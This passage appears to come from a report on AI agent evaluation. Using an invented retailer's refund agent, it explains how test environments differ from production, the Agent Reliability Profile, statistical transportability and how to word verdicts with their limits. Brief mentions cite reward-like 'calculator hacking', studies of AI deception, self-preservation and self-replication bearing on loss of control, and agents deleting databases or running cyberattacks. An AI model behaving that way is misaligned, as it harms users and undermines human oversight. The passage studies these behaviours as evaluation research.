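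| Payment service | A mock that never fails (measured: no failures in 1,200 calls) | A live service; 2% of calls time out (measured: payment logs) | More wrong refunds, mainly double payments | No | More than 3% of calls time out in a week, or the service changes how it handles repeated requests |
| Refund limit | $50 (measured: the mock refused $51) | $500 (document: refund policy) | Larger losses per mistake; effect on the number of mistakes unknown | No | The limit rises, or the agent gets a new credential |
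| Memory | Emptied after each ticket (measured: a marked note did not carry over) | Customer notes kept for 90 days (configuration) | Unknown; notes may expose repeated claims or mislead the agent | No | The retention period changes, or the harness writes or retrieves notes differently |
| Work queue | 400 tickets, one at a time (measured: run log) | 3,000 tickets a day, six workers (measured: ticket log); 0.5% of tickets arrive twice (owner) | More double refunds; delays if the agent can't keep up | No | The number of workers, the mix of tickets or the time before redelivery changes |

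Filling in the sources exposes two weak entries. Until the retailer tries a $501 refund, its only evidence for the $500 limit is a policy document. It also doesn't know which model version it is running in production.

"No" in the fifth column means that nobody has measured the effect of the difference, even if someone has measured both values. The entry stays "No" if a test is only planned. Once the retailer has forced timeouts on its test tickets and counted the payments, it can replace "No" with the result.

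The last column works best with numbers. People could disagree about when to apply "Retest if the payment service becomes less reliable", but software can check the timeout rate against a 3% threshold every week. The threshold matters because small changes in the timeout rate affect many tickets. If the rate rose from 2% to 4%, tickets with at least one timeout would rise from about 176 a day to about 346.

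### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose a more formal record, the Agent Reliability Profile. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, is leading the work, and the September 2026 draft is open for comment. The group suggests that industries other than finance could adapt it.

A Profile covers one deployment. At a minimum, the institution records the deployment's model and version, harness and policy settings, tools, credentials and roles, operating environment (including the company that hosts the model), accountable owner, and when this configuration was in force. If several agents work together, the institution also records how they communicate, what each may delegate, and how credentials pass between them.

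The scope of the claim about a deployment D has five parts:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| T | Autonomy tier: how much the agent does without a person, and who or what takes over when it can't continue | T4, if nobody approves refunds in advance and software blocks anything outside the agent's limits |
| O | Operational design domain: the use, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure | Refund tickets from the retailer's own customers |
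| A⁺ | Permitted classes of action | Read orders, save notes, write to customers, pay refunds |
| A⁻ | Prohibited classes of action | Change permissions, create other agents |
| C | Control envelope: the approvals, restricted credentials, limits, logs and other safeguards around the agent | A $500 limit that the payment service enforces; a log of every payment |

The tiers run from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without anyone's approval at the time. An agent whose limits or fallback are unspecified gets the label U, for unprofiled. The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, roughly by how hard they are to undo. Moving funds, including paying a refund, counts as irreversible.

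Each part of the scope can be tested, and the deployment can fail each test. The claim about permitted actions is false if the agent's credential allows anything outside A⁺, and the claim about controls is false if a safeguard exists on paper but not in the running system. The domain claim is false if the agent keeps working after leaving its domain. For example, the refund agent should stop and ask for help if a ticket turns out to be an insurance claim.

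The complete Profile adds four elements to the scope:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}

E is the evidence, with a source label for every important entry. F is a set of floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere cannot offset. If the invented retailer made "never pay the same refund twice" a floor, one duplicate refund in testing would block the Profile even if the agent handled 99% of tickets correctly. V records how long the claim lasts and what ends it, and I records the issuer, the deployment, the method and the signatures.

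### The environment-fidelity statement

Hsu and colleagues ask for an environment-fidelity statement that describes how closely the test matched the deployment's tools, data, policies, access permissions, response times, failure conditions and population, and lists any other known differences.

That list doesn't include memory or the work queue. The invented retailer would have to add both as known differences, and a company that treated the list as complete might leave them out.

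The draft is also inconsistent about when a Profile needs the statement. Its table of minimum contents mentions it only for benchmark results from a shared environment, while its section on methods calls for it with every result. The broader rule makes more sense because a test run on a company's own systems can also differ from production, as the invented retailer's test did in all five rows of the record.

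### How long a Profile lasts

Every Profile has an expiry date and an invalidation list. The list sorts changes into those that invalidate the claim, those that require a partial retest and those that don't matter. Software can read the list, so an inventory system could suspend a Profile on the day a provider releases a new model version.

According to Hsu and colleagues, the claim normally ends if the agent moves into a new domain, gains a more consequential type of action, loses an important control, or gets a new model or harness that could change the tested behavior. Letting the invented refund agent close customer accounts would end the claim, but going from six workers to eight might only require retesting the queue. The Profiles in both of the draft's worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts, last at most one month.

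Many institutions build agents on a shared internal platform. The platform then has its own Profile, and the agents' Profiles rely on it for some of their controls. This saves a lot of repeated testing, but if the platform's claim fails, every agent Profile that relies on it becomes void. A single mistake in the platform's Profile could therefore undermine hundreds of others.

### Three levels and a separate flag

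The strength of the evidence varies between Profiles. At Level 1, the institution compiles a Profile from its own documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same kind of tests there.

A separate comparability flag shows that an independent assessor has run the agent in a shared reference environment with hidden, changing tasks. The flag doesn't raise the level, because success there adds no assurance about how the agent behaves in production.

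An institution can reach different levels for autonomy, domain, actions and controls. The headline level is the lowest of the four:

L(headline) = min{L(T), L(O), L(A), L(C)}

Suppose an independent assessor has verified the invented agent's domain, actions and controls, but the only evidence on autonomy is a policy requiring staff to approve each refund. Autonomy is at Level 1 and the other three are at Level 3, so the headline is Level 1. An average of 2.5 might lead a reader to assume that someone had checked whether staff review the refunds. The claim is that the agent is reliable under all four conditions together, so strong evidence about its controls can't make up for missing evidence about staff review.

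The drawback is that an agent with Level 1 evidence on everything would get the same headline. Profiles therefore show all four levels alongside the headline. The levels describe only how rigorous and independent the evidence is, so a Level 3 agent doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes than a Level 1 agent.

The Profile is still a proposal, and the draft contains no trial results. Hsu and colleagues plan to first check whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. Institutions would then compile Level 1 Profiles and measure the effort involved. The plan allows for stopping if this takes too much effort or doesn't help anyone make decisions. Hsu and colleagues also list basic open questions, including which changes require a full retest and which parts of a Profile best predict real incidents.

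### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring a fidelity record from some companies. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it doesn't cover a retailer that only uses such a model.

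The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories' model evaluations to "match the expected use context", for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. Developers judge that context from the products they plan and from how companies already use similar models. Evaluations must also match the abilities of likely misusers. The two requirements may call for different environments, since a determined attacker might add tools or get around filters that apply to ordinary customers.

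The code also requires external validity. Its glossary suggests developers can demonstrate this by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. Such a record is close to an environment-fidelity statement, but the glossary gives it as an example of good evidence and doesn't require it.

Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company deciding whether to use the model may therefore never see how the tests differed from its own planned use.

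Singapore AISI addresses evaluators of complete systems, whose situation is closer to the invented retailer's. In July 2026, it advised them to access the system as its users do, reproduce its tools, guardrails and filters, and isolate the test from live services. Its advice covers how to build a realistic environment but doesn't include a form for recording the remaining differences. The institute acknowledges that evaluators still need shared reporting standards.

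A separate best-practice document from Singapore AISI (2026) does not cover agent evaluations. It refers readers to other sources on topics such as sandbox configuration, including guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

NIST published that voluntary guidance in January 2026 as a draft for comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents and has a section on reporting results. In August, NIST (2026) published another draft for comment, which ANSI (2026), the US standards organization, describes as a four-stage method for building customized assessments, including those of agents.

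Hsu and colleagues note that in April 2026 the US federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on managing model risk. US banks therefore have less guidance for these systems than their usual rules might suggest.

### What evaluators report now

Public reports often lack even the details needed to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. It checked whether each result included a few basic settings, such as the temperature and token limit, and, for agents, the harness, evaluation plan and evaluation limits. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Every agent result lacked both the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits.

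Developers reported fewer test settings for their own models than outside evaluators did. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had tested, developers reported none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators reported an average of 16.6%. Part of the gap may reflect how the database gathers results, since it might miss settings mentioned only in a paper's text.

Results from different organizations also often disagree. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where more than one organization reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Without the test settings, readers can't tell whether the organizations ran different tests or got different results from the same one.

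A smaller audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), covers papers that introduce benchmarks. It reports that the eight agent papers describe the harness and tools at least in part, but don't identify the exact test environment by its digest. A digest, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does. None of the eight reports the cost of running the model. Twelve papers are too few to describe the whole field, but publishing a digest would be an easy improvement.

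These audits measure how well evaluators describe the test. Even a report that listed every test setting would not describe production, so the shortage of fidelity records is probably worse than these figures suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) comes closer to covering production, because it compares eight developers' reports with the EU code's passage on use context. One entry notes flexible token limits in cyber evaluations, which is evidence of how hard the evaluators pushed the model, but a customer would still need to know what limits apply in its own product.

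### Cost and automatic capture

Filling in records takes time that evaluators may prefer to spend on more testing. Reuel and colleagues found that earlier checklists were burdensome, led teams to repeat one another's work and were never widely adopted. Their own system avoids new forms by collecting information from existing databases.

Software can capture much of the record at the start of each run, including the harness version, the tool list, the credentials and the model name that the provider returns. Hsu and colleagues propose a tool that reads an institution's documents and settings, drafts a Level 1 Profile and marks any conflicts for a named owner to resolve. The captured values still need checking against the running system.

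Automatic capture also can't fill in the columns that require judgment, such as the likely effect of 90 days of customer notes. For the invented retailer, though, those columns need only a few short entries from someone who already knows the system.

Skipping the record may only postpone the work. A commentary in SC Media argues that evaluators should produce a dated "receipt" for every run, listing the harness version, the network access the run actually had, the targets, the model and safeguard settings, and a reference to the stored evidence. If an evaluator later discovers a faulty configuration, it can look up which customers' runs used it. Without receipts, it may have to reconstruct old tests by hand after the logs have expired.

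### Confidentiality and hashes

Publishing a detailed record can help people who want to exploit the agent. If the invented retailer published its record, a fraudster would learn that nobody had tested how the agent handles timeouts. Vendors may also object to having their tool descriptions, prompts and security settings published.

The usual approach is to keep a full version of the record for people who need it and publish a shorter one. With the receipts SC Media describes, an evaluator could tell a customer whether a fault affected the customer's runs without revealing anything about other customers.

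The retailer could also give an outside assessor a hash of its test tickets before the test and show the tickets privately later. If those tickets produce the same hash, the assessor knows that nobody swapped them in the meantime. A plain hash would not hide a short value such as the refund limit, because anyone could hash every round number and look for a match. The retailer would need to add a secret random string to such a value before hashing it.

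Hashes identify files and reveal tampering, but they don't show that a file's contents are true. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) makes this point about an agent harness, noting that hashes are no substitute for certification by an outsider. The study also recorded the provider's name for the model but had no permanent copy of the version behind that name. Hashing couldn't fill this gap, because a company that relies on a hosted model can hash its own prompts and tools but not the model's weights, which it never receives.

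### Records that go out of date

A record can become false without anyone at the company changing anything. The provider might update the model, the payment service might slow down, or customers might start sending different complaints. A monthly expiry date limits how long an outdated claim stays in the record, but a change on the second day could still go unnoticed for four weeks.

Triggers tied to live data respond faster. An alarm on the retailer's payment logs can go off when timeouts pass 3%, and a daily check can detect changes in the model's output. Other changes are harder to monitor. NIST (2026) used three workshops and a literature review to examine how organizations monitor deployed AI systems, and reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

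Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which a Profile expires after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh information. This protects against alarms that fail silently, but it takes more work, and busy staff might renew records without checking them, as tired reviewers do when they approve refunds.

### Long lists and unknown differences

A record with 200 rows could be accurate and still mislead if the one that matters is on page nine. Ranking the rows by consequence helps. The invented retailer could estimate how much each difference might add to its daily losses, using figures from the earlier examples and assuming that every additional wrong refund is for $500:

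| Difference | Possible extra loss per day | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Payment timeouts | $150 to $17,000 | The 60 refund calls that time out lead to between 0.3 and 34 double payments |
| Model update | $15,000 | The error rate rises from 1% to 2% |
| Refund limit | $13,500 | The 30 wrong refunds are for $500 each instead of $50 |
| Repeated tickets | Up to $7,500 | All 15 repeated tickets lead to a double refund |
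| Customer notes | $150 | The agent retrieves a false note on 0.3 tickets a day and pays a wrong refund each time |

The estimates are rough, and they shouldn't be added together because some of the losses overlap. But they do suggest testing timeouts first, since the timeout row has the widest range and the retailer could narrow it by forcing timeouts in the mock, without risking any money.

A bad assumption can push an important difference to the bottom of the ranking. Customer notes rank last only if each false note affects one customer. A note containing a false general rule could move them to the top, so the record should include the assumption next to the estimate.

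The hardest objection to recording differences is that a record can include only those someone has noticed. OpenAI learned how much its simulation underestimated calculator hacking only when it compared the forecast with real use. A careful list may also make readers overconfident because it looks complete.

Comparing the forecast with production after release can at least show that something is missing. Suppose the example retailer counts 50 wrong refunds a day instead of the forecast 30, and its tests of the known differences account for 12 of the extra 20. The other 8 belong in the record as an unexplained gap. The retailer would then know roughly how large the remaining problem was and have a reason to keep looking for the cause.

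## What a result supports beyond the environment tested

After recording how its test differed from production, the hypothetical retailer still has to decide what it can conclude from 4 wrong refunds in 400 tickets. Forecasting 30 wrong refunds a day assumes that the test and production environments are the same.

### The argument for a limited conclusion

The case against simply carrying the 1% over to production has three steps:

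1. An agent's behavior depends on its whole deployment and on the work it receives.
2. The test observed one deployment handling one set of tasks.
3. A claim about a different deployment therefore needs another premise: either the differences don't affect the behavior in question, or someone knows how they affect it.

Not every part of a deployment matters to every behavior. In Li's experiments with failed tool calls, changing the harness made almost no difference to how often agents repeated an action. The first step of the argument requires only that any part might matter and that testers often can't tell in advance which ones will. An effect measured in one environment also may not carry over to another. In Chen's language experiments, the same change had opposite effects in the shop and airline tests.

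The second step is true of the retailer's test but not of every test. A tester can run the same agent with several kinds of payment fault, and the result then covers all of them. A claim about any condition outside that set still needs another premise.

The third step holds even though the simplest hypothesis is that the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong everywhere. The 400 tickets are not good evidence for that hypothesis, and *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined before a certain date was green. That fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but fits equally well the hypothesis that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

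The retailer has the same problem. "The agent gets 1% of refunds wrong" and "the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong when payments succeed" both fit the results from all 400 test tickets, but only the first applies to the roughly 176 production tickets a day that hit a timeout. Nobody has a reason to expect blue emeralds, but there are good reasons to expect an agent to make different mistakes when a payment fails.

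Reynolds describes four kinds of evidence that can support the missing premise. The retailer could observe the agent in production through a pilot, or vary a feature it suspects of affecting the result, such as timeouts. It could repeat the test in new settings, for example with tickets from another season. It could also rely on background knowledge, for example that the design of a payment page can't affect an agent that never sees the page. Much of the support has to come from background knowledge, because nobody can test every difference.

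*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that there is no defensible way to interpret an average benchmark score unless someone can justify the assumptions connecting test data to future use. It also points out that past conversations don't determine what users will send next, since that depends partly on the model's replies and the product's design.

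### What the score compares

Suppose one model scores 62 on an agent benchmark and another scores 58. Zhu and colleagues argue that this difference can support several conclusions, depending on two choices by the tester. One is the candidate: the model alone or the complete agent. The other is the condition policy, which determines whether everything outside the candidate stays fixed or varies across a set of conditions declared in advance. The two choices produce four kinds of question:

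| Candidate | Other conditions fixed | Other conditions deliberately varied |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model does better in this harness? | Does the model keep its lead in other harnesses? |
| Complete agent | Which agent does better under the same external rules? | Does the agent still do well when payments fail? |

If two runs differ in anything besides the candidate and the declared variations, nobody can tell whether that caused the difference in scores. Zhu and colleagues compare this to motor racing, where a faster lap can't be credited to the engine alone because the car, driver, tires and strategy also affect the time.

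The same change can test different things depending on the candidate. Rewording the prompt can test whether a model is robust, meaning its performance holds up across different conditions. But if the candidate is the complete agent, the prompt is part of it, so rewording the prompt creates a different agent.

What a test is meant to measure also determines whether a limitation makes the score inaccurate or only restricts where it applies. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a low token budget that stops an agent partway through a cyberattack. If the test is meant to measure the agent's general ability to carry out attacks, the score is a poor measurement even within the test. If it is meant to measure the agent with exactly that budget, the score may be accurate, and the problem arises only when someone applies it to an agent with a larger budget.

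The invented retailer tested a complete agent under fixed conditions. Its result could support a comparison with another agent tested in the same way, but it doesn't show how either agent would perform with a different payment service.

### The case for standard environments

Zhu and colleagues argue that a fair comparison between models requires testing them under matching conditions, which need not be identical to production. They are responding to the objection that sandboxes leave out what makes real work difficult. They also argue that a test can be both controlled and realistic. WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites hosted by the tester, is realistic and repeatable. Comparisons of complete agents can use live services if all the agents get the same kinds of task, access rules, grader and budget.

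This is a good argument for using sandboxes to compare candidates. It doesn't justify using a sandbox score to predict the error rate in production, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim it does.

For some purposes, a standard environment is better than a faithful one. Companies often adjust a production harness to suit the model they already use. Suppose the retailer has spent six months rewriting its prompts to prevent one model's mistakes. If it then tests a rival model in that harness, the rival may do worse because the prompts don't suit it. A standard harness would give a fairer comparison, although Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that no harness is completely neutral.

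The retailer still has to choose a model for its own harness, and a model's lead can vary a lot between harnesses. In the AlphaEval study of professional tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 by about 25 points in Claude Code but by only 6 in GitHub Copilot. It would make sense for the retailer to use standard tests to shortlist a few models, then test each one in its own deployment, with time to adjust the prompts for each.

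Improving a test environment makes new results harder to compare with old ones. If the retailer added timeouts to its mock and upgraded its model in the same week, it couldn't tell which change had affected the error rate. Zhu and colleagues recommend running some of the same candidates in both the old and new versions of a benchmark. If all their scores shift by about the same amount and their ranking stays the same, the old and new results can form one series. Otherwise, testers should treat the two versions as separate tests.

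### When a result can move to a new setting

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) distinguishes two ways a result can apply beyond the observed cases. Generalizability is whether a result from a sample, such as 400 tickets, holds for the population the sample came from, such as all the tickets the retailer could have put through the same sandbox. Transportability is whether the result holds for a different population, such as production tickets.

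*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) sets out a mathematical theory of transportability. It begins with an imaginary medical trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older, so the average effect there may differ. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, researchers can estimate New York's average effect by weighting the trial's result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

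Their formula is about treatments that researchers assign. The retailer only wants to estimate an error rate, so it can use a simpler version:

P*(y) = Σ P(y | z) × P*(z), summed over every condition z

Here y is a wrong refund and z is a condition a ticket may meet. P(y | z) is the error rate under that condition in the test, and P*(z) is the share of production tickets that meet it. The asterisk marks production quantities.

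Suppose 40 of the 400 test tickets involved orders with several items, and the agent made 2 of its 4 mistakes on those. Its error rate would be 5% on these orders and about 0.56% on the other 360 tickets. If 30% of production tickets involved several items, the estimate for production would be:

0.70 × 0.56% + 0.30 × 5% ≈ 1.9%

The retailer would then expect about 57 wrong refunds a day instead of 30. The estimate is rough because it relies on two mistakes in each group, but it corrects for the different mix of orders.

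The correction works only if the agent responds to each condition the same way in both environments. If production used a newer model that made more mistakes on orders with several items, the 5% would be wrong, and changing the weights could not fix it. The test also has to include every condition that occurs in production, because the formula needs an error rate for each one.

Pearl and Bareinboim use diagrams to show where two settings may differ. Arrows connect causes to effects, and an extra arrow marks each part of the process that might work differently in the new setting. In the retailer's diagram, one extra arrow would point to the timeout rate, a difference that weighting can correct for. If the provider might have changed the model, another extra arrow would point directly to the agent's mistakes, and the retailer would need new data from the production model. The retailer could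 remove that arrow by pinning the model to the version it tested.

When the retailer leaves out an extra arrow to some part of the process, it is therefore claiming that this part is the same in test and production. If it drew an extra arrow to every part, it would be assuming that the two had nothing in common, and it could not transfer any result.

Statistics alone can't determine where the arrows in a causal diagram belong. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same data can fit two causal explanations that require different formulas for applying a result to another environment. The retailer therefore needs to know why its environments differ, and that depends on how its systems work.

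They also criticize researchers who list "threats" to a finding without stating the assumptions that would allow it to apply elsewhere. Listing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." A test report that ends with "results may vary in production" also names a threat without stating its assumptions. The retailer's report would be more useful if it said that its estimate assumes customer notes have no effect, because a colleague could then check that assumption.

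AI researchers have begun to use these ideas. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) applies them to a simulated experiment, in which years of experience vary, on whether AI helps people find software defects. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly not adopted them.

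### How wrong the refund estimate could be

With 4 errors in 400 tickets, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The interval covers only sampling error, the chance that another 400 tickets in the same sandbox would have produced more or fewer errors. It does not account for differences between the sandbox and production.

About 5.9% of production tickets meet at least one timeout, and the test included none. Even if the retailer takes the observed 1% as exactly right for the other tickets, it knows nothing from this test about the error rate after a timeout. That rate could be anything from 0% to 100%:

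Lowest: 0.941 × 1% + 0.059 × 0% ≈ 0.94%

Highest: 0.941 × 1% + 0.059 × 100% ≈ 6.8%

The production rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.94% to 6.8%, or about 28 to 205 wrong refunds a day. Allowing for sampling error would widen the range to 0.3% to 8.3%. Running more tickets without timeouts would reduce the sampling error, but even a million of them would leave the 5.9-point gap caused by timeouts.

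The same method works for missing records. Chen describes an audit in which Gao and Zhou (2026) report a benchmark score as a range. The lower end counts every run with insufficient evidence as a failure, and the upper end counts them all as passes. In a test of retail customer-service agents, one of 300 records lacked evidence of the final state, which widens the range by only a third of a percentage point, whereas the retailer's untested timeouts affect 5.9% of its tickets.

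The retailer can narrow its range cheaply by testing the missing condition. If it ran 200 more tickets with forced timeouts and the agent made 20 mistakes, the error rate for those tickets would be 10%. The new estimate would be:

0.941 × 1% + 0.059 × 10% ≈ 1.5%

That is about 46 wrong refunds a day, assuming no other difference matters. Sampling error in the 200 new tests would only move the estimate to somewhere between about 1.3% and 1.8%. Most of the statistical uncertainty would come from the original 400 tickets, so the retailer should next test more tickets without timeouts.

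The 10% error rate after a timeout depends on how often the payment had already gone through. Suppose the agent made 1 mistake in the 100 new tests where it had, and 19 in the 100 where the payment was still in progress. The 10% average would then apply to production only if timeouts there were split evenly between the two cases. If the payment were still in progress in 90% of production timeouts, the error rate after a timeout would be 17.2%, and the overall rate would be about 2.0%. If it were still in progress in only 10%, the overall rate would be about 1.1%.

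Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem in which researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. New Yorkers and Angelenos with the same language skills might differ in age and so respond differently to the treatment. The retailer's "timeout" category is too broad in the same way, because it includes both timeouts where the payment has gone through and timeouts where it hasn't. The retailer would need payment records as well as timeout counts to choose the right weights.

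### Combining results from separate tests

Companies often combine several results to reach a conclusion that none of them supports alone. Reynolds gives the example of two studies. In one, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the tester supplies the relevant documents. In the other, lawyers catch 99% of the fake citations in drafts from a legal search tool. Both results could be true even if a fifth of the final memos omit an important case, because neither study measured omissions.

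Reynolds cites a similar case involving real products. Vendors of legal research tools had advertised that their tools avoided hallucinations, or false statements by a model, because they drew on trusted databases. A study by Magesh and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The vendors had inferred the quality of the answers from the quality of the databases without showing that one led to the other.

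Before combining two results, Reynolds recommends checking whether they concern the same system, kinds of task, operating conditions, outcome and period. The outcome is easy to overlook. Kirgis and colleagues cite research finding that software maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench. A result about passing tests therefore isn't enough to show that a company would accept the code.

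Results can match on all five points and still give a wrong answer when combined. If the invented agent proposes 30 wrong refunds a day and reviewers catch 60% of planted errors, 12 wrong refunds a day would reach customers, provided that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Suppose a better model proposes only 15 wrong refunds a day, but they look more convincing and reviewers catch just 20% of them. Then 12 would still reach customers, and the retailer would have paid for a better model without reducing that number. It can avoid this mistake by measuring how many wrong refunds remain after review for each model.

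### Observed failures and clean runs

A single failure can establish that something is possible, but a clean run can't establish that it is impossible. If the invented agent pays one customer twice during a test, it can pay twice under those conditions. If it makes no double refunds in 400 tickets, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 22 a day, at 95% confidence. This comes from a common approximation for tests with no failures:

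highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean runs

To show with the same confidence that double refunds happen less than once a day, the retailer would need about 9,000 tickets without one. Those tickets would also have to include timeouts and repeated deliveries at the rate they occur in production. Zhu and colleagues note that no finite set of variations can show that an agent is robust in every deployment.

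A failure observed in testing may not occur in production either. For example, the agent might refund someone twice because the mock payment service never updates the order record. The retailer has to check whether the real service has the same problem. This is usually much easier than ruling out every possible cause of a double refund, because the retailer can start from the transcript of one run.

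This difference affects how much evidence a tester needs. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few confirmed incidents can be enough for a safety finding. If the concern is that a coding agent might delete a database, there will be few suspected cases, and a person can check each one. The greater risk is missing a real deletion, so testers should design the search to avoid that.

It is easier to show that an agent has an ability than to show that it lacks one. One successful cyberattack in a sandbox shows that an agent can carry out that attack under those conditions, but ten failed attempts don't show that it can't, especially if each one ran out of tokens.

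In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of behaviors and abilities such as deception, self-preservation and self-replication in models released up to mid-2025. They found that none of the studies had high external validity and that the overall evidence made loss of human control over AI systems "weakly plausible". They stress that this describes the strength of the evidence and doesn't mean that the risk is low.

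Artificial tests could make these dangers look larger or smaller than they are. Some studies prompted models in unusual ways, so the behavior they found might not occur in normal use. Other dangerous behavior might appear only in settings the tests left out. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviors. Strong evidence about those behaviors is lacking partly because researchers take sensible precautions.

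### Do these limits make testing useless?

Production always differs from a test in some way, so a test can justify releasing an agent only if its result supports claims about conditions other than those tested. If a result applied only to identical conditions, a test on Monday would give the retailer no evidence about how the agent would behave on Tuesday.

The argument requires only a reason to think that the differences don't matter, or an estimate of their effect. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that nothing would transfer to a completely arbitrary setting, but researchers usually run studies because they consider the intended setting similar enough. The retailer's 200 timeout tests provide such a reason by replacing a range of 0.94% to 6.8% with an estimate of 1.5%, even though the payment service is still a mock.

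Some decisions also don't require an accurate error rate. To choose between two versions of its agent, the retailer needs the sandbox to affect both similarly. For example, OpenAI's replays of past conversations were worse at predicting a problem's exact rate than at predicting whether it would become more or less common.

Other decisions depend only on the worst case. If each wrong refund cost $50, then 205 a day would cost about $10,250. A retailer that could afford this for a short trial might go ahead without further tests. At $500 each, 205 wrong refunds would cost about $102,500 a day, which is a strong reason to test timeouts first.

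A company can also avoid making a broader claim than it needs. Reynolds gives the example of a law firm that samples its own research requests and checks the final memos after lawyers have reviewed them. The results could justify using the tool for that work even if nobody knows whether the model is good at legal reasoning in general. The retailer could likewise run a small pilot and measure wrong refunds directly.

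The retailer could change production to match its test. It could pin the model, keep the $50 limit at first and send every ticket with a timeout to an employee. Staff would handle about 176 tickets a day, and the agent would handle the other 2,824, none of which would have timeouts. At a 1% error rate, the agent would make about 28 wrong refunds a day. The retailer would still have to consider customer notes and the shared queue, but it could launch without relying on an untested claim about timeouts. It could give the agent more of the work as new tests support it.

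The objection is strongest for differences that nobody has noticed. No argument can rule them out, and a company may have to decide anyway. Reynolds recommends marking each claim as supported, defeated or unresolved, which at least prevents a lack of evidence from being mistaken for a good result. The retailer's managers might reasonably approve a small release while the effect of customer notes is unresolved, as long as they know they are accepting this risk.

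### Wording a verdict

A properly limited verdict states what the testers observed, under which conditions, and what it assumes about any other setting. The following examples use the invented retailer's figures, along with some possible results from further tests:

| Result | Overbroad verdict | Properly limited verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong refunds in 400 tickets | "The agent is 99% accurate." | "The agent made 4 wrong refunds in 400 tickets with a $50 limit, no stored notes and no payment failures. We have no evidence about tickets with timeouts." |
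| No double refunds in the same 400 tickets | "The agent never pays twice." | "We saw no double refunds in 400 tickets without timeouts. A rate of up to about 0.75% would be consistent with this, even without timeouts." |
| One double refund after a forced timeout | "The agent will pay customers twice every day." | "The agent can pay twice if a payment is still in progress when the call times out. We don't yet know how often this happens in production." |
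| Error rates of 1% without timeouts and 10% with them | "The agent can handle payment failures." | "The error rate rose from 1% to 10% when we forced a timeout. We did not test longer outages." |
| Model A makes significantly fewer errors than model B in the same harness | "Model A is the better model for refunds." | "Model A made fewer errors than model B in this harness, on these tickets and with these settings." |

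*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares ways of grading customer-service agents, using two models from one family and two kinds of customer service. It warns against applying its specific figures, such as how often the graders disagreed, directly to other settings. It says that its finding that a widely used grader can miss a serious type of failure should carry over. The distinction is sensible because showing that something can happen takes much less evidence than showing how often it happens in other settings.

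Chen likewise presents the method for finding faults in graders as tested on particular software and does not claim that it works in general.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that measure how access to AI affects people's work, but much of its advice also applies to agent tests. It recommends that researchers define the population they want to draw conclusions about and state when readers should not extrapolate from the findings. It also suggests describing any extension of the findings to a new model or setting as uncertain until someone has repeated the study or analyzed the differences.

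People often repeat a headline number without its conditions, as many news reports did with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The most important condition should therefore appear in the same sentence as the number. After its timeout tests, the invented retailer might write:

> If the untested differences listed below have no effect, we expect about 46 wrong refunds a day in production, or 1.5% of tickets. This estimate combines 4 errors in 400 tickets without a timeout and 20 errors in 200 tickets with one. We assume that payments which time out in production go through, fail or remain in progress about as often as in our tests. We have not tested the effects of the current production model, customer notes, the $500 refund limit or the shared queue. The estimate no longer applies if the model changes or if more than 3% of payment calls time out in a week.
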